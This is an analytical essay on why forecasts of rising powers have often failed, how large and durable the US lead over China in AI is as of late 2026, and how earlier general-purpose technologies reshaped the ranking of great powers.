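All of these use market exchange rates. At those rates, China's GDP reached about three quarters of America's in 2021, then fell to 63% in 2025. According to official figures, China's economy grew faster than America's in real terms throughout those four years. The ratio fell because American prices rose by roughly a sixth while Chinese prices hardly moved, and the yuan lost about a tenth of its value against the dollar.

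Forecasters in 2010 expected China's rapid growth and the yuan's rise to continue. In Goldman's original projection, stronger currencies accounted for about a third of the large emerging economies' gain in dollar GDP. A collapse in Chinese property and an ageing population then also slowed China's growth. At purchasing power parity, however, China's economy passed that of the United States in the mid-2010s and is now about a third larger. A 2010 forecast that China would be ahead by 2019 was therefore right at purchasing power parity but badly wrong at market exchange rates.

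### The three-day war

American and British intelligence correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine in February 2022, but their expectations of what would follow were much less accurate. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told congressional leaders that Ukraine would "fall in 72 hours", as Carafano recalled in *Why Gen. Milley's Ukraine War Prediction Missed by a Mile* (2022).

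Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien examined 181 articles and reports for *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS. They found that ten to twenty analysts dominated the public discussion and nearly all of them expected Russia to win quickly. *The Economist* thought Russian forces might reach Kyiv as easily as the Americans had reached Baghdad in 2003. An article in the online journal War on the Rocks said that Russia could do "almost anything" militarily in Ukraine.

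These analysts relied on counts of soldiers and equipment, and on Russia's recent successes in Crimea and Syria. Russia had 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, and 1,857 combat aircraft to 160. Yet newspapers estimated the Russian force on the border at 175,000, which was smaller than Ukraine's active army and had to cover a front of about 1,000 kilometres. Hew Strachan writes in the study's foreword that Canadian, British and American officers had been training Ukrainian units for years and knew how much those units had improved. In Britain, at least, officials filed those officers' reports under defence engagement and never passed them to the people assessing the balance of forces.

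Russia's air force failed to destroy Ukraine's air defences, and its ground troops ran short of supplies. Ukrainian forces drove the Russians back from Kyiv within weeks and later retook the city of Kherson and much of the land around Kharkiv. Some analysts later argued that their forecasts were nearly right, because Russian paratroops almost secured an airport outside Kyiv on the first day. Cohen and O'Brien reply that a column driving from the airport into a city full of armed civilians might well have got stuck, as Russian troops did in Mariupol.

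Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, disputes that there was a consensus about Russia's military strength. She points to specialists who had warned for years against exaggerating it. In 2016, for instance, the Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll called overestimation a greater danger than underestimation. Renz argues that politicians and pundits created the image of an unstoppable army after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and ignored anyone who questioned it.

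Cohen and O'Brien collected more forecasts, but they were already the analysts' most prominent critics in 2022, and they chose which sources to count and how to read them. According to both accounts, decision-makers expected a short war. One of the specialists also conceded, in *Start with the Political* (War on the Rocks, 2022), that how the Russians fought had shocked many in the field.

Cohen and O'Brien argue that the forecast also affected the war, because Western governments held back weapons they thought Ukraine would be defeated too soon to use. Russia's larger population and industry matter more the longer a war lasts, and Strachan admits that some of the pre-war pessimism began to look less foolish as the fighting dragged on.

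### Four different mistakes

Growth is the easiest thing to extrapolate and one of the most dangerous. If a country's output is a fraction r of the leader's, and it grows faster by g a year, it catches up after

T = ln(1/r) / g

years. With r at one half, Samuelson's date of 1984 needs Soviet growth to be 3 percentage points faster, and his date of 1997 needs 1.9. So a difference of about one point moved the overtaking by thirteen years. For China at 63% of American GDP, a three-point advantage in dollar growth gives 15 years and a one-point advantage gives 46.

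Differences in countries' growth rates rarely last. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found that a country's growth in one decade poorly predicts its growth in the next, and that very fast growth usually falls back towards the world average.

Another mistake is to count inputs as if they were outputs. Samuelson did this with Soviet investment, Feigenbaum and McCorduck with Japan's research programme, and the analysts of 2022 with Russian aircraft. Measuring output is also difficult, because the result depends on the prices used. The CIA estimated that Soviet output in 1955 was 27% of America's at Soviet prices and 53% at American prices. It usually quoted an average of the two, which hid the fact that the choice of prices could roughly double the estimate.

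A military's cost to the economy is harder to observe than its weapons. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from less than 8% of national output to between 11 and 13%. Its analysts had found hardly any additional weapons, but they had learned that the same weapons cost the Soviet economy far more than they had believed, so the country was weaker than it had looked. Beckley's idea of net resources is meant to correct the error of overlooking such costs.

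The remaining mistake is to leave out skill, allies and resolve, as most forecasters did with Ukraine. Including them does not always help, since Cline included resolve and it made his forecast worse. Renz explains that morale and leadership change quickly and that their effect depends on the particular war, so nobody can look them up in advance like a number of aircraft. A government can at least find out which of its guesses depend on them, for example by asking whether Kyiv would still fall in three days if the Ukrainian army fought hard.

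### Forecasts that came true

All four cases are famous because the forecasters were wrong, so they cannot show how often such forecasts fail. Goldman Sachs also predicted in 2003 that China's economy would pass Germany's within four years and Japan's by 2015, and it did so in 2007 and 2010. The CIA was right about the Soviet slowdown and the invasion of Ukraine.

The best systematic record of political forecasts is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). It covers about 28,000 predictions that 284 experts made over nearly two decades, on questions such as whether a government would fall or a country's defence spending would rise. The experts did little better than chance. Events they had called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they had called certain did not happen. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than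 those who drew on many, and famous experts did worse than obscure ones.

Simple statistical rules, some of which just assumed that recent trends would continue, beat Tetlock's experts. This is only a limited defence of Samuelson, because he extended a trend over two or three decades, while Tetlock asked mostly about the next few years. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by about five years out.

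Some subjects are easier than others to forecast over long periods. In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

Forecasters have also underestimated national power. In January 2014 the NATO Defense College held a conference called "Does Russia Matter?", which concluded that Russia was neither a threat nor a partner. Russia seized Crimea within weeks, and Western opinion swung to the exaggerated view of Russian power that proved wrong in 2022. In 1977 the CIA predicted that Soviet oil production would peak at no more than 600 million tons a year and then drop sharply. Production reached 624 million tons in 1987.

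Recent forecasts about AI have mostly been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, were furthest off. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

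Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was close on most benchmarks, though 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. Eighteen months is also a short period for judging whether people habitually underestimate AI. Those who underestimated it this time may overcorrect, as Western governments did about Russia after 2014.

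### Is the age of rising powers over?

In "The Stagnant Order" (*Foreign Affairs*, late 2025), Beckley argues that for the first time in centuries no country is rising fast enough to overturn the global balance of power. It is too early to tell whether this forecast is right. Great powers used to rise through population growth, industrialisation and conquest, and he thinks all three largely no longer drive such rises. China's workforce is shrinking and its growth is slowing. Russia, Japan and Europe stalled earlier. India has a young population, but too little education and too weak a state to make full use of it. That would leave the United States ahead of a small group of ageing powers, despite its debts and political troubles. Beckley doubts that AI will change economies as much as industrialisation did.

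Other specialists had already disputed his view of China. The economist Nicholas Lardy argued in "China Is Still Rising" (2024) that China's GDP had fallen relative to America's mostly because of changes in prices and exchange rates, which can reverse. Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, who both worked on China policy in the Biden administration, warned in "Underestimating China" (2025) that Americans were swinging from fear to complacency. They stressed China's scale. It has about twice America's manufacturing capacity and builds far more ships.

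Beckley makes the stronger argument about growth rates. Fast growth usually fades, and population is one of the few things forecasters can predict decades ahead, because nearly everyone who will be 30 in 2050 has already been born. Lardy is right about the exchange rate, though, and the Japanese case shows how far it can mislead in either direction. Beckley's forecast is weakest in its breadth, because it fails if a single large country finds a new source of growth, and past growth rates contain little information about what AI will do.

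### Confident claims about AI

Todd's results are compatible with the failed forecasts about rising powers, because people can underestimate how good AI models will become and still overestimate what a government will gain from them. Someone who correctly forecast progress on FrontierMath deserves some trust on the next benchmark, but not much on whether China would back down in a crisis over Taiwan.

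Past forecasting failures are also weaker evidence against AI dominance than they look. The forecasts for the Soviet Union, Japan and China were mostly about a challenger catching up with the United States. Aschenbrenner claims that whoever leads on superintelligence will pull away. If that leader is the United States, a record of failed challengers does not count against him. Many people argue for his claim by extending a steep curve for a decade and then assuming that the resources at the end of it would make other states obey, and the record does count against that reasoning.

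Certainty that AI will not be decisive deserves no more trust than certainty that it will. Events that Tetlock's experts called impossible still happened about one time in seven. That figure doesn't transfer directly to AI, because Tetlock asked about fairly ordinary political events and no state has ever dominated the whole world. But the record of political forecasting doesn't justify putting the chance that AI will be decisive at zero.

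An alarming forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the danger of Soviet growth. Partly because of his policies, American growth over the next four years was twice what it had been in Eisenhower's second term. A forecast of AI dominance could spur a rival in the same way.

Most claims about AI dominance are too vague to score. For example, there is no agreed test for "America will dominate by 2035." A forecaster could instead give a probability that the United States will produce more than 35% of world output at market exchange rates in 2035, up from about 26% in 2025.

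## How large is today's AI lead, and how long could a lead last?

In late 2026 the best Chinese AI models are probably about half a year behind the best American ones. Published estimates run from a few weeks to almost a year, mainly because they measure different things. The American lead in compute is much larger, perhaps tenfold. The two countries are closer in talent, which is harder to count.

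### The gap in model capability

The research group Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. The open-weight models have been four months behind on average. That is a fair proxy for the gap between the two countries, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

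The US government's testers find somewhat longer gaps. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested China's DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Beijing company's model, released in June, was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched an American model only four months older.

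NDTV reported that Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. But the institute was testing narrow hacking tasks, and *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes its finding that the gap was larger outside those tasks.

In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the top American models in tests of front-end coding, which is building the part of a website that users see. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the best American models on Epoch's index. On FrontierMath, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. By late November, Ahmed reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are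 under threat* (2026) that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, declared the gap "effectively closed". It put the American lead at 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). That figure comes from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* gives the underlying scores as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

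Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. A 39-point lead means voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Expressing the lead as a percentage of the score is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, the gap would become 8% even though the votes were the same. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) was still quoting a gap of around 3% in October. The votes do show that ordinary users barely notice the difference. In *As the world debates the risks of AI*, Chan and Castillo (2026) quote the China specialist Samm Sacks calling the gap "narrow and fragile", which fits the evidence better than "closed".

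### How to turn a gap into months

Epoch AI measures how far the best Chinese model trails on any given day by how long ago the leading American model was last no better, counting scores within one point as equal. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. That fourteen-month gap is the largest on record.

This method is backward-looking. A government would often rather know how long the trailing country will need to reach the leader's present level, which requires a forecast. By extending both countries' trends, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, about eleven months after its release. Using the same index, scaling01 found a backward-looking gap of about five months. The two figures would be equal if both countries advanced at the same steady pace, but Mythos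 Preview was a jump in capability.

The amount of progress in a month also varies. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 14 points a year on the index between September 2024 and the time of its estimate. At that pace, the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in 2026 would equal seven months of progress, but Epoch measured four. The frontier must have risen faster than before, or in bigger jumps. At the end of 2025, the best American model was about nine points ahead of the best Chinese one, so the gap has shrunk in months but hardly changed in ability.

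The choice of test matters even more. These are some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Fixing reported software bugs | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks on a web browser's software | 21.4% | 57.2% |

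The similar scores in the first two rows don't show that China has caught up, because both models get nearly everything right on those tests and developers can train for tests whose questions are public. On the program-rewriting test, the one CAISI keeps secret, the American model scored almost twice as high. Z.ai placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the secret test.

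Unreleased models also make the lead harder to measure. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, selected partners got the model in April, and the public got Fable 5, which is about as capable, in June. A comparison of public releases would have missed more than three months of the American lead. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. This difference makes Chinese companies look closer to American ones than they are. The gap between public models is the right measure for a business choosing a model to buy, but unreleased models may matter more for national power if the government can use them.

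### Compute and talent

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis of chipmakers' plans which projects that Huawei's chips will supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures cover new production and leave out the foreign chips that Chinese companies already own, smuggle in or rent abroad. The paper also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls.

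Individual companies show a similar gap. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. These two are much smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance, so the comparison exaggerates the national gap. Chinese start-ups also have far less capital to buy chips, as the researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April.

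China's greatest strength in AI is its researchers. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) examined researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, compared with 59% and 11% in 2019. Conference papers are a poor guide to the work that companies now keep secret. Still, few people on either side argue that China is short of good researchers, and Anthropic calls Chinese AI talent world-class.

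### What shortens a lead

A country that is behind doesn't have to repeat the leader's work, and even knowing that something is possible saves a lot of time. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and kept the method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did much the same, and published how it had trained the model.

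Most Chinese developers publish their weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counts over 100,000 models that others have built from Alibaba's Qwen family. American companies can study these models too, so open weights help third countries approach the frontier more than they help China catch up with the United States. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models closed.

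In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's outputs. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models.

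Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps Chinese AI development. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States. It focuses on distillation because the effect is plausibly large and American companies could do something about it. Interconnects doubts that distillation explains how Chinese companies keep up. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, American companies could make their lead last longer by holding their models back, but this would not work if the progress is mostly homegrown.

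A country that stole the leading model's weights would close the gap in capability at once. A model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter and fits on an ordinary hard drive. The country would still need chips to run the model, and with a tenth of the leader's compute it could run roughly a tenth as many copies. It would also fall behind again when the next model came out, unless it had stolen the training methods as well.

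Staff take those methods with them when they change jobs. This matters most between companies in the same city, but researchers also return to China from American universities and laboratories. China depends on these returning researchers less than it used to. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work.

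### What a compute deficit is worth

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Each year, in other words, developers need only a sixth as much compute to reach the same level of ability. Suppose two countries share all their algorithms but one has five times as much compute. The other can match the leader's present models once efficiency has improved fivefold. If D is the compute deficit and E the yearly improvement in efficiency, this takes

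T = ln D / ln E = ln 5 / ln 6 ≈ 0.90 years

or about eleven months. By then the leader will have moved on, so the trailing country stays about eleven months behind.

The result assumes that ability depends only on compute multiplied by efficiency, so data and skill make no difference. It also assumes that both countries get each new algorithm on the same day, that the algorithm works as well for small training runs as for large ones, and that the trailing country's compute stays the same while it catches up. Changing some of these assumptions changes the delay a good deal.

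| Case | Delay |
|---|---|
| Fivefold deficit, efficiency improves sixfold a year | 11 months |
| Trailing country's compute also doubles every year | 8 months |
| Algorithms reach the trailing country six months late | 17 months |
| Efficiency improves only threefold a year | 18 months |
| Elevenfold deficit | 16 months |

Each row after the first changes only one variable. A large chip advantage produces a surprisingly short lead when algorithms spread freely, and keeping algorithms secret for six months lengthens the lead as much as a far larger chip advantage would.

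A rough check suggests that Chinese companies do better than the formula predicts. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about a sixteenth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5. By the formula, Kimi should have been about nineteen months behind, or thirteen if China's compute was doubling every year. On Epoch's index it was about seven months behind. The difference could be due to distillation, better engineering, or an error in the estimate of GPT-5's compute, which Epoch labels speculative.

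Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a reason to doubt estimates like that one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he writes that outsiders have typically overestimated the training compute of Claude models. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress.

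This is in tension with Anthropic's own paper from seven months earlier, which attributes most past gains to using more compute. Both could be right about different periods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to the earlier paper, this is because a company with more chips can run more experiments and so finds more algorithms. A country with less compute can therefore follow closely but will struggle to take the lead.

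### What could lengthen a lead

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls have held back China's compute, but Chinese companies still get access to restricted chips. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because the rules cover the sale of chips, not their remote use. The controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, so they may lengthen the lead this decade but shorten it in the next.

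American companies could try to protect their lead through secrecy. They already publish much less than they did ten years ago, and they could also keep their best models away from customers, which would stop rivals from training their own models on the outputs. But they would lose the income that pays for the next model. Their lead could still shrink if someone stole the model weights or a rival found the same methods independently, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models.

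AI that does AI research could have a much larger effect. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. AI agents take over part of the work of developing AI.
2. The developer finds better algorithms sooner.
3. Those algorithms produce better models, which take over more of the work.
4. The leader has the best agents first and more chips to run them on, so its research speeds up before its rival's does.
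5. The distance in ability grows even if the rival goes through the same stages six months later.

If the leader's research becomes three times as fast, a six-month lead amounts to progress that used to take eighteen months.

The first step is now happening. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

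Doubling in seven months is fast, but doing 46% of tasks doesn't mean doing 46% of research. People choose which tasks to hand over, and they presumably keep the ones they expect the agents to do badly. The work left to people also limits how much AI can speed up research. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90% of all AI research instantly.

Experiments may be the hardest part of AI research to speed up, because chip speed limits how quickly a training run can finish, and AI agents compete with experiments for the same chips. These limits would slow the feedback in which AI speeds up AI research, but they wouldn't necessarily help China, since the country with more chips could still run more experiments. Ideas may also get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) showed that doubling the density of computer chips took more than eighteen times as many researchers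 as it had in the early 1970s. If AI research follows that pattern, part of any speedup will only offset the growing difficulty.

The rival can also use the leader's agents. If an American company sells its best model to the public, Chinese developers who get around the access rules can use it for their own research. To keep the feedback to itself, the company has to keep the model private. These limits make a runaway lead uncertain but don't rule it out, and the step that looked most speculative a year or two ago now has the best evidence.

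### Can democracies lock in a lead of one or two years?

Anthropic thinks they may be able to. Its May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI to transform economies and armed forces.

In the first scenario, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a major advance in 2028, China doesn't have anything similar until 2029 or 2030. Other countries run their economies on American AI, and Washington has the leverage to get Beijing's cooperation on safety and trade.

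In the second scenario, Washington has done little, or has loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing has put them to use faster across its economy and army. Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread through poorer countries, while Chinese hackers get deeper into foreign power grids and networks. China gains power without ever having the best model. Anthropic treats capability as only one of four fronts in the competition, along with adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability.

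A lead of 12 to 24 months is arithmetically plausible. With an elevenfold deficit, shared algorithms and Chinese compute that doubles every year, the formula gives almost twelve months. If new algorithms also take six months to reach China, it gives sixteen. Anthropic therefore needs both of its main policies, against chip smuggling and against distillation, to work. The gap after GPT-4 gives reason to doubt that a lead can be "locked in". The United States was fourteen months ahead, a lead of the size Anthropic wants, and lost about half of it with chip controls already in force. Anthropic would answer that the loopholes were open the whole time. It would also profit from measures that hold back its Chinese competitors, which doesn't make it wrong but is a reason to check its evidence.

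Two weeks later, Jeffrey Ding disputed seven of the paper's assumptions in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his ChinAI newsletter. The most important is that AI will matter so soon. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and Ding jokes that it is always two years away. The paper also claims that a government could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Ding replies that electricity took decades to change armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and supply.

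If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead of 18 months in 2028 is worth much less. The drawbacks of chip controls then matter more, because China has time to build supply chains that later controls can't affect. Ding also considers the choice between an American and a Chinese AI system a false one. The American search company Perplexity, for instance, has offered its subscribers a Chinese model. He doubts that China would put AI to use faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt earlier technologies such as cloud computing.

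Ding's argument is weaker on whether AI will speed up its own development. He concedes that this could make AI different from earlier technologies, but his main counterexample is three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up their agents' bad work. OpenAI's agents have improved a lot since then, and the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) forecasts that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. That forecast may also slip, but the joke about the moving date is less persuasive than it was in May.

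On distillation, Ding mostly questions Anthropic's right to complain, given that the company paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. That criticism may be fair, but it is irrelevant to how much Chinese models benefit from American ones. Anthropic most needs to answer his argument that a lead would take a long time to matter. That argument and Anthropic's claim that a longer lead is achievable may both be true.

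### What experts expect by 2035

*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports on a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations ran among its members and partner institutes in spring 2026. The survey drew 362 responses. Asked how widely the ability to build frontier AI would be spread by 2035, 46% of respondents expected it to be concentrated and 54% expected it to be diffused. Only 10% gave a score between 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100.

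The split is hard to interpret because the survey measured expectations about how many actors would be able to build frontier AI, not how far ahead the leader would be. On its scale, 0 meant two or three such actors and 100 meant dozens, and the council counted everyone who answered below 50 as expecting concentration. An expert who expected the United States and China to stay level, with everyone else far behind, would therefore be in the same group as one who expected American dominance.

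The respondents were also unusual. Of those who gave their location, 84% were in North America, and only 39% rated themselves as familiar with the technical side of AI. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. Opinion could also shift with events. More than 65% thought a major open-source frontier release would spread the capability, while more than 60% thought a government takeover of a leading AI company would concentrate it.

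RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) also treats concentration as crucial. It sets out eight scenarios and contrasts centralised development, in which a few governments or companies control AGI, with decentralised development, in which many actors can build it. Centralised development could give the United States a large advantage, but it could equally give one to a rival. Decentralised development spreads power among more states and to companies and other private groups, so a government could stay ahead of all others and still lose some control over events.

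## How did earlier general-purpose technologies change the ranking of great powers?

New technologies have helped countries rise before, and political scientists disagree about how. The older view is that a state rises by dominating a new industry, while Jeffrey Ding argues that it rises by bringing a new technology into ordinary use across its economy. A lead of half a year in frontier AI models could be very valuable under the older view. Under Ding's, a country could be first to invent everything and still fall behind if it was slow to put its inventions to wide use.

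### Two accounts of how a state rises

In the leading-sector account, a cluster of inventions every few decades creates an industry that grows much faster than the rest of the economy, such as cotton textiles in the 1780s or chemicals a century later. The country whose firms enter the industry first has few competitors, so it can charge high prices, export worldwide and spend the profits on more research and a bigger navy. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, attributes past hegemony to "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". The monopoly ends when rivals learn to make the same goods, and the next cluster of inventions gives another state a chance to lead.

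Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that a general-purpose technology does little for productivity until many industries have rebuilt their equipment and routines around it. Ordinary engineers, not great inventors, do most of that work. A country that trains a lot of these engineers adopts the technology more widely, so its productivity grows faster than its rivals' for decades. It can then turn the extra wealth into military strength.

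| | Leading-sector account | Ding's account |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, while rivals are few | Late, often after four or five decades |
| Where growth appears | In a few new industries | Across most of the economy |
| What puts a state ahead | Inventing first and keeping rivals out | Adopting more widely, wherever the invention was made |
| Institutions that help | Elite scientists and research laboratories | Broad technical education, and close links between universities and ordinary firms |

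Ding tests the two accounts against the history of Britain in the first industrial revolution, the United States and Germany in the second, and Japan and the United States in the computer age.

### Britain and the machines

Cotton fits the leading-sector account well. British inventors built new spinning machines in the 1760s and 1770s, and British yarn became far cheaper than anyone else's. By the 1830s, cotton goods made up about half of Britain's exports.

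In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with Schneider, Ding argues that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands because iron machinery spread gradually through the whole economy. He thinks cotton gets too much credit for Britain's rise. Britain had James Watt, who greatly improved the steam engine, but it also had higher average technical literacy, with many machinists and early mechanical engineers who could put the new machines to work in different trades.

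The two accounts differ most clearly on breadth, which economic historians have debated. Peter Temin proposed a test in 1997. If only cotton, iron and a few other industries had become more productive, Britain should have exported their products and imported other manufactured goods. But it exported many other goods too, including hardware and glass, which suggests that productivity was rising widely. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley replied in 2000 with a model of the British economy in which most industries became no more productive. The model still produced exports of those other goods, because Britain had to pay for the imported food its growing population needed. So the trade figures are compatible with either view, and the British case doesn't clearly favour Ding.

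Mechanics' institutes, which gave evening lectures to working men, are one of his main institutional examples, but most of them opened after 1820. That timing fits his claim that the gains came late, though it also means the institutes can't explain the growth of the previous forty years.

### America, Germany and the standard part

By 1914 Germany made most of the world's synthetic dyes and had the best research universities. On the leading-sector account, Germany should therefore have overtaken Britain. Instead, the United States overtook Britain in efficiency, even though it was behind Germany in chemistry. Angus Maddison estimates that output per head in 1913 was $5,301 in the United States, $4,921 in Britain and $3,648 in Germany, in 1990 dollars.

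Ding credits what people at the time called the American system of manufactures. Machine tools cut parts precisely enough to fit any copy of the product, so workers no longer had to file each piece by hand. The method spread from guns to sewing machines and bicycles, and then to much of American industry. Land-grant universities, which Congress funded from 1862, trained practical mechanical engineers all over the country.

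This case is better evidence for Ding's argument than the British one, because the country with the most impressive science didn't have the highest productivity. But two facts limit how much it can explain.

Population accounts for most of the difference in size between the American and British economies in 1913. America's total output was about 2.3 times Britain's, and its population was about 2.1 times as large, while output per head was only 8% higher. Population's share of the difference is about nine tenths when measured in logarithms, which let the two factors add up. Interchangeable parts may explain why Americans became slightly richer than the British, but they don't explain the difference in population.

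The other is that America may not have caught up through manufacturing. A 1998 study by Stephen Broadberry compared productivity by sector and found that American manufacturing was already about twice as productive as British manufacturing in the 1870s. The United States and Germany gained on Britain afterwards mostly by moving workers off farms and improving their services. Ding can reply that the American system began before 1870, and that machine-made goods such as typewriters also helped offices. Still, if better factory methods drove the overtaking, the manufacturing gap should have widened more than it did.

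The leading-sector account is wrong about the top of the ranking in this case, but Germany's rise shows that a state can become very dangerous to its neighbours without reaching the top. By 1913 Germany made slightly more of the world's manufactures than Britain, and it took a large coalition to defeat it in the First World War.

### Japan and the computer

In the 1980s, many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, and Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and important kinds of memory chip. But Ding reports that Japan's total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) stalled after reaching about 90% of the American level.

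According to Ding, Japan made excellent electronics but was slower to use computers in the rest of its economy, especially in services. It concentrated computer science in a few strong universities and trained too few software engineers. American universities were more decentralised and set up new degrees faster, and the United States also attracted programmers from abroad.

Output per hour in American business grew by 1.5% a year in the early 1990s and by 2.4% a year from 1996 to 2001. Computers, software and telecoms equipment, including efficiency gains in making them, contributed about 0.9 percentage points of that annual growth in the earlier period and 1.8 in the later one. That increase is enough to account for the whole acceleration.

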